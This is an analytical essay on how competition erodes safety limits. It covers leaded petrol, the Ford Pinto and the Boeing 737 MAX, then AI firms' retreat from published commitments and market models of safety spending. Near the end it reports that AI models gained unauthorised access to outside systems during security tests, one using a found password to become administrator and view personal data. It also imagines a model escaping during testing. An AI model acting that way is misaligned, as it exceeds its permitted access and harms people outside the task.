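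Regulation ended the use of leaded petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers adopted the converters to meet the smog limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted lead-free fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to offer it from 1974. The agency also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in other petrol on health grounds. Ethyl challenged that order in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The agency cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

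For most of this time, neither customers nor courts put any pressure on the makers. A motorist who paid more for unleaded petrol would have breathed the same air. A child who lost a few points of intelligence could not show that lead was the cause, let alone whose lead it was. Without successful claims, insurers had no liability to price. In 1980 the English Court of Appeal threw out claims against BP and Shell by children who said that exhaust fumes had harmed them, because the petrol had complied with the government's limit.

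### The Ford Pinto

People burned in a Pinto knew who had made the car. Ford began designing it in 1968 to compete with Volkswagen and other small-car makers, aiming for a weight of at most 2,000 pounds and a price of at most $2,000. The fullest official account is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). It leans towards the victims, because the jury had sided with them and the judges had to read the evidence in their favour.

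By that account, Ford was in such a hurry that it settled the Pinto's styling before much of the engineering. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision and a row of exposed bolts in front of it. In Ford's tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank moved forward and the bolts or other parts punctured it. A shield between the tank and the bolts would have cost $2.35 per car. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear collision with a full-sized car at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive in charge of crash tests, testified that top management knew all this and went ahead to save money.

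In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour ran into it. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw survived with severe disfigurement. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter. The trial judge thought $125 million excessive and reduced it to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld both the award and the reduction.

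The $3.5 million punitive award may have done little to deter Ford. In an April 1971 report that was an exhibit at the trial, Ford engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective linings or padding to the fuel tanks of many Ford models, and estimated that the delay would save $10.9 million. The punitive award was less than a third of that, and little more than a day of Ford's 1976 profit. Compensation to both families brought the total to about $6.6 million, still less than the estimated saving. However, Ford faced more than a hundred other lawsuits over such fires, so its total bill was larger.

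The appeal court wanted punitive damages to deter companies where official penalties did not. It noted that federal law capped fines for breaking car safety standards at $800,000 for a related series of offences, and reasoned that an award would not deter a company that could write it off as a business cost. But the law did not let Gray's heirs claim punitive damages for her death. Her estate could have claimed them because she lived for three days, but nobody could have if she had died instantly.

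### The memo and the myth

The best-known document in the affair is a different one. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap, and the magazine also printed a calculation from an internal Ford memorandum as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*. It compares the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles avoided:

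| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, rebuts the popular story that Ford used this calculation to decide that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay their families. Ford prepared the memo in 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale, to argue against a proposed federal rule. The memo is about fuel leaks when cars roll over, not rear-end collisions. Its 12.5 million vehicles are a year's sales by the whole American industry. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not what Ford expected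 to pay in court. The Grimshaw jury never saw the memo.

The calculation was therefore an ordinary part of regulatory lobbying. Calculations of this kind can be a reasonable way to set a safety standard but still give a bad answer, and the result of this one depended heavily on the value it put on a life. The change would have been worth making if a death was valued at about $690,000 or more, which is roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million.

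Schwartz also doubted that the car was unusually deadly. Mother Jones put the number of burn deaths at 500 or more "by conservative estimates", but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, counted 27 deaths in the rear-end collisions it investigated. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article that draws on Schwartz, gives a yearly rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. It also reports that the Pinto's death rate from all causes was somewhat lower than the average subcompact's in both 1975 and 1976.

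But the accusation was about fires after rear-end collisions, and a larger set of data put the Pinto's rate of these about 22% above that of comparable cars. Schwartz advised caution with this figure too, because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back, and because later Pintos had a safer design. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, drove cars into the backs of parked ones at just under 40 miles per hour, and the tanks of both a Pinto and its rival, the Chevrolet Vega, leaked. But *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the Vega had passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed.

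Schwartz's corrections make the popular story less sensational, but Ford still knew from its tests that the tank was vulnerable and put off cheap remedies. The delay broke no rule, because the federal standard for rear-end collisions did not apply until the 1977 models.

The recall was slow to come. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked the regulator for one in April 1974, citing three deaths and four serious injuries, and says the regulator did not act on its petition until 1977. The regulator opened an investigation after the Mother Jones article appeared, and the Grimshaw verdict followed in February 1978. That June, days before a critical television programme, Ford agreed to recall the cars, which the regulator estimated at about 1.4 million. It promised to fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield for the tank, similar to the $2.35 part it had earlier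 left out.

Criminal law added little. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto fire in August 1978, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. A conviction would have cost Ford at most $30,000 in fines, as the law professor Richard Epstein pointed out in *Is Pinto Criminal?* (1980). Publicity, a civil jury and a regulator together brought about the recall, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Insurers tested and publicised the weakness, but Ford kept selling the car without the shield for years afterwards.

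### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's buyers were far better informed than Ford's. Airlines employ engineers and test pilots and negotiate orders worth billions. In December 2010 Airbus offered them the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but once American Airlines was ready to order hundreds of jets from Airbus, Boeing decided in 2011 to put new engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967.

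Boeing marketed the 737 MAX by saying that airlines' existing 737 pilots could fly it after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. So anything that made the MAX feel different to pilots threatened sales.

The 737 MAX's new engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the fuselage that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots pulled it up.

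The main public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, so it is a party document, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to give this result to the regulator or airlines, and did not. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots did not know it existed.

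The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf. According to the committee, one of these employees at Boeing agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra training. In 2016 another asked inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Nobody passed these concerns on to the FAA, and the design kept both weaknesses.

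On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Lion Air had asked Boeing about simulator training for its pilots in 2017, but Boeing staff had talked the airline out of it. After the crash Boeing began work on a fix and reminded pilots of an emergency procedure, while the 737 MAX kept flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

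China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. It stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020, when the FAA approved software that compares readings from both sensors. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had worked hard to avoid. Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

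Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put the losses from the 737 MAX crashes in the billions of dollars. Boeing had estimated in January of that year that they would exceed $18 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and the cost of disrupted production. Insurers helped pay bereaved families' claims but had played no part in approving the design.

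In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA and suspended the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The department based the penalty on what Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. It later found that Boeing had breached the agreement. After a judge rejected a plea bargain, the department settled in 2025 for a further package of about $1.1 billion and had the charge dismissed.

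The two official accounts differ on how much commercial pressure was to blame. The committee lists pressure to keep up with the A320neo first among its explanations, along with faulty technical assumptions and a culture of concealment. In the 2021 agreement, the Justice Department blamed two technical pilots for misleading the FAA about MCAS, and stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The committee's account explains more of the record, because the two pilots neither chose to rely on a single sensor nor made the promise to Southwest. But the committee did not show that Boeing's managers understood the danger and accepted it for the sake of sales. Much of its evidence is consistent with engineers misjudging how pilots would react, at a company that had strong reasons not to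 check their assumptions.

### Why customers and courts did not prevent it

Boeing's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the market enforces safety. Its product was identifiable, its customers were powerful, and its losses from the failure were many times the cost of caution. If simulator training would have cost $243.6 million and the crashes cost $18 billion, avoiding the training was against shareholders' interests unless the chance of such a disaster was below about 1.4%. An accurate view of its own interest would have been enough for the company to choose differently, even without an ethical limit.

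Boeing's customers did punish it, but late and weakly. Before the crashes, airlines could not react to software they had not heard of, and they had rewarded Boeing for keeping pilot training cheap, which saved them money but gave Boeing a reason to hide the software. Afterwards, an airline that wanted to leave could turn only to Airbus, which had a waiting list of several years. The people who died were the airlines' customers, and few passengers choose a flight by aircraft model.

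The delay between a decision and its legal consequences also weakened the deterrent for individuals. James McNerney, who ran Boeing when it launched the MAX, retired years before the first crash. At Ford, about seven years passed between the decision to leave out the protection and the verdict. A manager who misses a launch date faces the consequences immediately, but may have left the job by the time a lawsuit is filed.

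Ford and Boeing eventually faced liability, and the prospect of it may make other manufacturers more careful. The makers of leaded petrol faced little liability, and selling it was lawful and remained profitable for decades. Asbestos makers did face liability, because their victims developed recognisable diseases and could sue. An ethical limit on lead could have prevented much of the harm to the public, but the companies that profited from it did not adopt one.

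AI shares some of these features. Developers test their own models and learn of many dangers before anyone else, as Ford and Boeing did. Business customers may reward speed and convenience without seeing the risk behind them. Some of the harm AI does may be as hard to trace to one company as lead in the air, which would leave boycotts and lawsuits without an obvious target.

### What famous failures leave out

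These cases show that commercial pressure can override caution, but not how often it does. People remember them because they ended badly. When an engineer persuades a company to fit a $2.35 shield, there is no trial or committee investigation to record the decision. Ten scandals could come from 20 products made under pressure or from 2,000, and the record of scandals would look the same. Aviation suggests that there are many of these unrecorded successes. The House committee described two crashes of a new model within five months as extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades. Boeing and Airbus had been fierce rivals throughout that time.

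Hindsight also distorts the picture. After a crash, investigators search hundreds of thousands of pages for warnings and usually find some. The files of aircraft that never crashed presumably contain warnings too, from engineers who were wrong or whose colleagues dealt with the problem in time. Investigators would also have to search those files to learn whether Boeing ignored more warnings than other manufacturers.

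Focusing on well-known cases can also hide harm. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the Volkswagen Beetle and one of the small Datsuns had considerably higher overall death rates than the Pinto, and asks why nobody wrote about "VW Madness". A burning car and an incriminating document make a better story than a higher rate of ordinary fatal accidents. Leaded petrol did far more damage than either the Pinto or the MAX, yet it caused little public alarm for forty years after the factory deaths. A fair test of how often commercial pressure overrides caution would start with a list of all the products in an industry, drawn up before anyone knew which would fail.

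## AI companies' own limits under competition

AI companies published some of their limits before anything had gone wrong, so readers can check what happened to those limits. Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a promise that could cost it a lot of money. By the end of April 2026, Google and Anthropic had withdrawn their promises, and OpenAI had left its own out of its new statement of principles.

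### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise resembles Ord's suggestion that one of two racing labs drop out so that the other has time to be careful.

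OpenAI cited the clause again in its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one way its structure guarded against bad incentives. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI said that without a cap it might try to capture unlimited value and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process.

The cap disappeared when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that no longer contained the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company seems to have stopped repeating the promise without formally revoking it.

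On his blog that month, Altman blamed the lure of AGI rather than competition. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. A promise to help the winner is less useful to someone who thinks that no single project should win. But the promise was also becoming less hypothetical, because by September 2026 Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and made safety their selling point, was "beating OpenAI at its own game", in the words of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* It is unclear whether this influenced OpenAI. Nobody outside the company could have invoked the clause, because OpenAI alone decided whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared its values.

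Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing developer, sued to hold the company to its founding mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned that mission.

### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company prepares for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

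There is some logic to this, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But every other developer can reason the same way. Suppose three companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a fourth blocks only 50%. Each of the three could argue that blocking only 60% would add little to the danger the fourth already creates. If all three did so, criminals would have four easy sources of help instead of one, and cutting off the fourth would no longer solve the problem. In Polborn's model, too, the most reckless competitor determines how careful the others can be.

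Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In the clause's favour, OpenAI has promised to announce any use of it, while a company without such a clause could weaken its safeguards quietly.

It could also shorten its tests. When OpenAI updated the framework, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The most specific allegation, about the later model GPT-4o, comes from *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event the next day, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

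OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. When the Washington Post reported on the hurried tests in July 2024, the company said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. The dates fit the allegation, but a company can time a launch to draw attention away from a rival without skipping any tests. Internal schedules and messages would be better evidence of what OpenAI gave up to meet the date.

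### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge was closer to a pure ethical limit, because it ruled out lawful work for willing customers. In 2018 many of its employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) recounts. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

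Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post the same day, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and the senior vice president James Manyika wrote that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). They also described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead (Fortune, 2025). They did not mention the dropped promises. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the closest the post came was a line about pursuing AI "responsibly".

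The blog post mainly describes competition between countries. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that refusing weapons work had cost Google its technical lead, and giving up a side business rarely has that effect. Google had more ordinary reasons to drop the pledge. Military contracts pay well, and Google made the change about two weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The case shows that a company can abandon an ethical limit after seven years, but it is weak evidence that competition between companies was the cause.

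### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise had more to do with the race between AI companies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models but not yet meet the safeguards for them. It also promised to plan its finances so it could afford a pause.

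Anthropic said in a footnote to its 2023 policy that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own models as acceptable merely because other companies' models posed one too. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic kept the commitment when it revised the policy in October 2024, but extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated the third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that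 few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

A complete rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy lists the safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited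 "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

In the two-company game, one company's caution lowers the risk of disaster even if its rival moves fast. Anthropic claims that in reality, pausing alone could make the world less safe. That is possible if a careful company at the frontier does enough good to outweigh the risk it adds, for example by inventing safeguards that others copy. But the claim is hard to check, and it resembles the excuse Falk and Szech suggested for the traders in their mouse experiment, that somebody else would make the deal anyway.

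The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
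| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait if a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. The race models predict the most danger in this situation, which the 2023 footnote addressed. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

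Anthropic now promises less about when it will stop, but the policy's disclosure rules became stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

### Requests for a common speed limit

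Many people inside AI companies say the companies cannot slow down enough on their own. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company lacked a clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI.

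Days later, Dario Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He said Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limiting the pace of progress, however, would require companies to coordinate, and he noted that some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

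On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real", but describes a race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. So Amodei thinks markets can spread good practices, but he still wants a law to control the pace. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

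Anthropic also announced that, even without a law, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

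The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a rough measure of how much longer a company would agree to wait if its rivals had to wait too. It is rough because Anthropic described the 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh, although share prices move for many reasons.

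### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, rejects this reasoning. In September he told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary, without asking for anything in return. Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, instead of having officials approve models (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He told CBS News that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

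Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the state to make rules that serve the industry, for example by burdening smaller competitors. There is some basis for suspecting this of the proposal by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the AI race. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leader may stay in the lead if everybody slows down together, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal.

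But the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a company that sincerely wanted to escape a race would ask for the same thing, so the request doesn't show the company's motive. The details of a law would be more informative. Rules that apply only to the most capable models affect the leading companies first, while expensive paperwork for every developer would mostly hurt small ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which counts somewhat against the charge.

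Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily also assumes that a company can do so without too much harm to itself. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay show that this is possible to some extent, but not that Anthropic could withstand a delay long enough to make advanced AI safe.

### Competition or better knowledge

Companies also change their policies in response to what they learn. Announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end. Some safeguards may also not be feasible yet. RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and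 thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

This explains why the 2023 policy needed revision, but not why Anthropic gave up the commitment to pause. Under that commitment, the lack of a necessary safeguard would have been a reason to stop. Anthropic changed the promise after learning that it might lead to a long halt, and its main argument was what competitors would do during that halt. Better knowledge and competition therefore both contributed to the change.

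The evidence is weaker for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI named competition in its safeguards clause but did not cite it as a reason for leaving the promise to step aside out of its principles, and Google wrote mostly about rivalry between countries. Such explanations are also not very reliable. A company that only wants more revenue can use competition as a respectable excuse, and one that has given in to a rival may prefer to talk about principles.

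The timing does not show whether competition caused the changes either. All four came between February 2025 and April 2026, when competition was intense but the US government had also turned against AI regulation. Anthropic lists the "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. Separating the two influences would require a frontier developer that faced the same politics without competitors, and none exists. The four cases also attract attention because the companies retreated, but companies have kept other limits, some of them to their own disadvantage.

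The cases show that companies faced few obstacles to changing their own limits. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a commitment to pause, which the board could amend after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. The board did not need the agreement of any customer, court or insurer.

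## Commercial rewards for safe and restrained AI

A company can drop a published limit whenever its board agrees, but it has little reason to drop one that earns money. Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product implies that many limits do earn money. This is more plausible for limits that prevent accidents harming customers than for those that prevent accidents harming third parties, who usually have no business to withdraw.

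### Which accidents buyers punish

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts AI accidents by victim and by size. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has a commercial interest in finding harms that the market fails to prevent. These examples are adapted from his:

| | Customer accident | Third-party accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user suffers a minor loss after following a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
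| Large and rare | An AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Customers most reliably punish developers for small, frequent accidents that harm the customers themselves. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, and reviewers publish rankings of how often each model does so. Such errors discourage banks from using AI in their core work, so a developer that eliminated these errors would gain a large advantage. Trout expects fierce competition to produce plenty of safety work on problems like this.

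Buyers have much less influence on rare disasters. They can't see whether a developer has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, and they have little reason to pay for the improvement if the victims would be strangers. Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions. Trout infers that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, although a survey of opinions is only indirect evidence of what companies spend.

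A milder version of the escaped-model scenario has since occurred. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. The owners of such systems can complain or sue, but they aren't customers, so they have no subscription to cancel.

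### Tsoy's model of safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market will pay for when accidents do cost the buyers money. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty. The developer pays nothing. Events happen in this order:

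1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for, which benefits only itself.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

Accidents add b/n^β to an agency's cost per sale, where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. In that case, an agency that does some of its own training will want √(bA/λ) units of data in total, where λ is the price of a unit and A measures how much the agency's profit rises when its own costs fall.

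An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win travellers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when travellers switch agencies. With five agencies whose services are moderately interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to an agency that makes it alone as to each agency when all five make it. Each agency therefore wants about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. The extra spending isn't wasteful in this example, because the amount of data that is best for agencies and travellers together is slightly higher still.

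Adding competitors can make a market less safe. If the number of agencies rises from two to five, each wants about 17% less data, because it makes fewer sales and so saves less by preventing accidents. Competing agencies still spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise profit.

The developer gains from safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the value that a safer model adds for the agencies. Suppose a safety project would cost the developer $6 million and save the agencies $10 million, and the developer can capture half of the saving. It would lose $1 million, so it won't do the project. The agencies would be willing to pay the $6 million between them, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has decided what to build. Agencies that do their own safety training will make up for what the developer left out, at a higher total cost.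 Those that rely entirely on the developer may end up with a less safe product.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The result also doesn't extend to harm to strangers, because b in the formula includes only the accident costs that the agencies bear. If an accident hurts people who can't sue, and no customer or regulator reacts, b is zero, so the agencies spend nothing on preventing it, however fiercely they compete.

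### Shared reputation

Companies may still lose money when strangers get hurt, because the public often blames a whole industry for one company's disaster. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reaction of the public and regulators damaged the American nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years. Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could likewise set back every developer, including the careful ones.

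When a disaster would cost every developer business, each company has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole. For example, a disaster might cost five developers $100 billion in lost business, split equally. If one of them spent $500 million to reduce the chance of it by one percentage point, that would save the industry $1 billion on average. Only $200 million of this would go to the company that paid, so each developer would rather rely on the others' precautions.

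A dangerous AI system can be released even if every company means well, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies each judge independently whether such a system is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%.

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, grades them and pressures poor performers. It once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but notes that the threat of government action helped sustain it. The owners also needed an accident to prompt them to act. AI companies have an industry body, the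 Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it could play a similar role.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide danger. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### What business customers ask for

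Contracts give some idea of what business customers want. In 2023 Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to protect business customers from copyright claims over material their AI products generated. Buyers normally have little reason to worry about harm to third parties, but copyright holders can sue the buyer as well as the developer, so the law gave customers a reason to care. Under these promises the companies would deal with the claims, but their models would not necessarily copy less.

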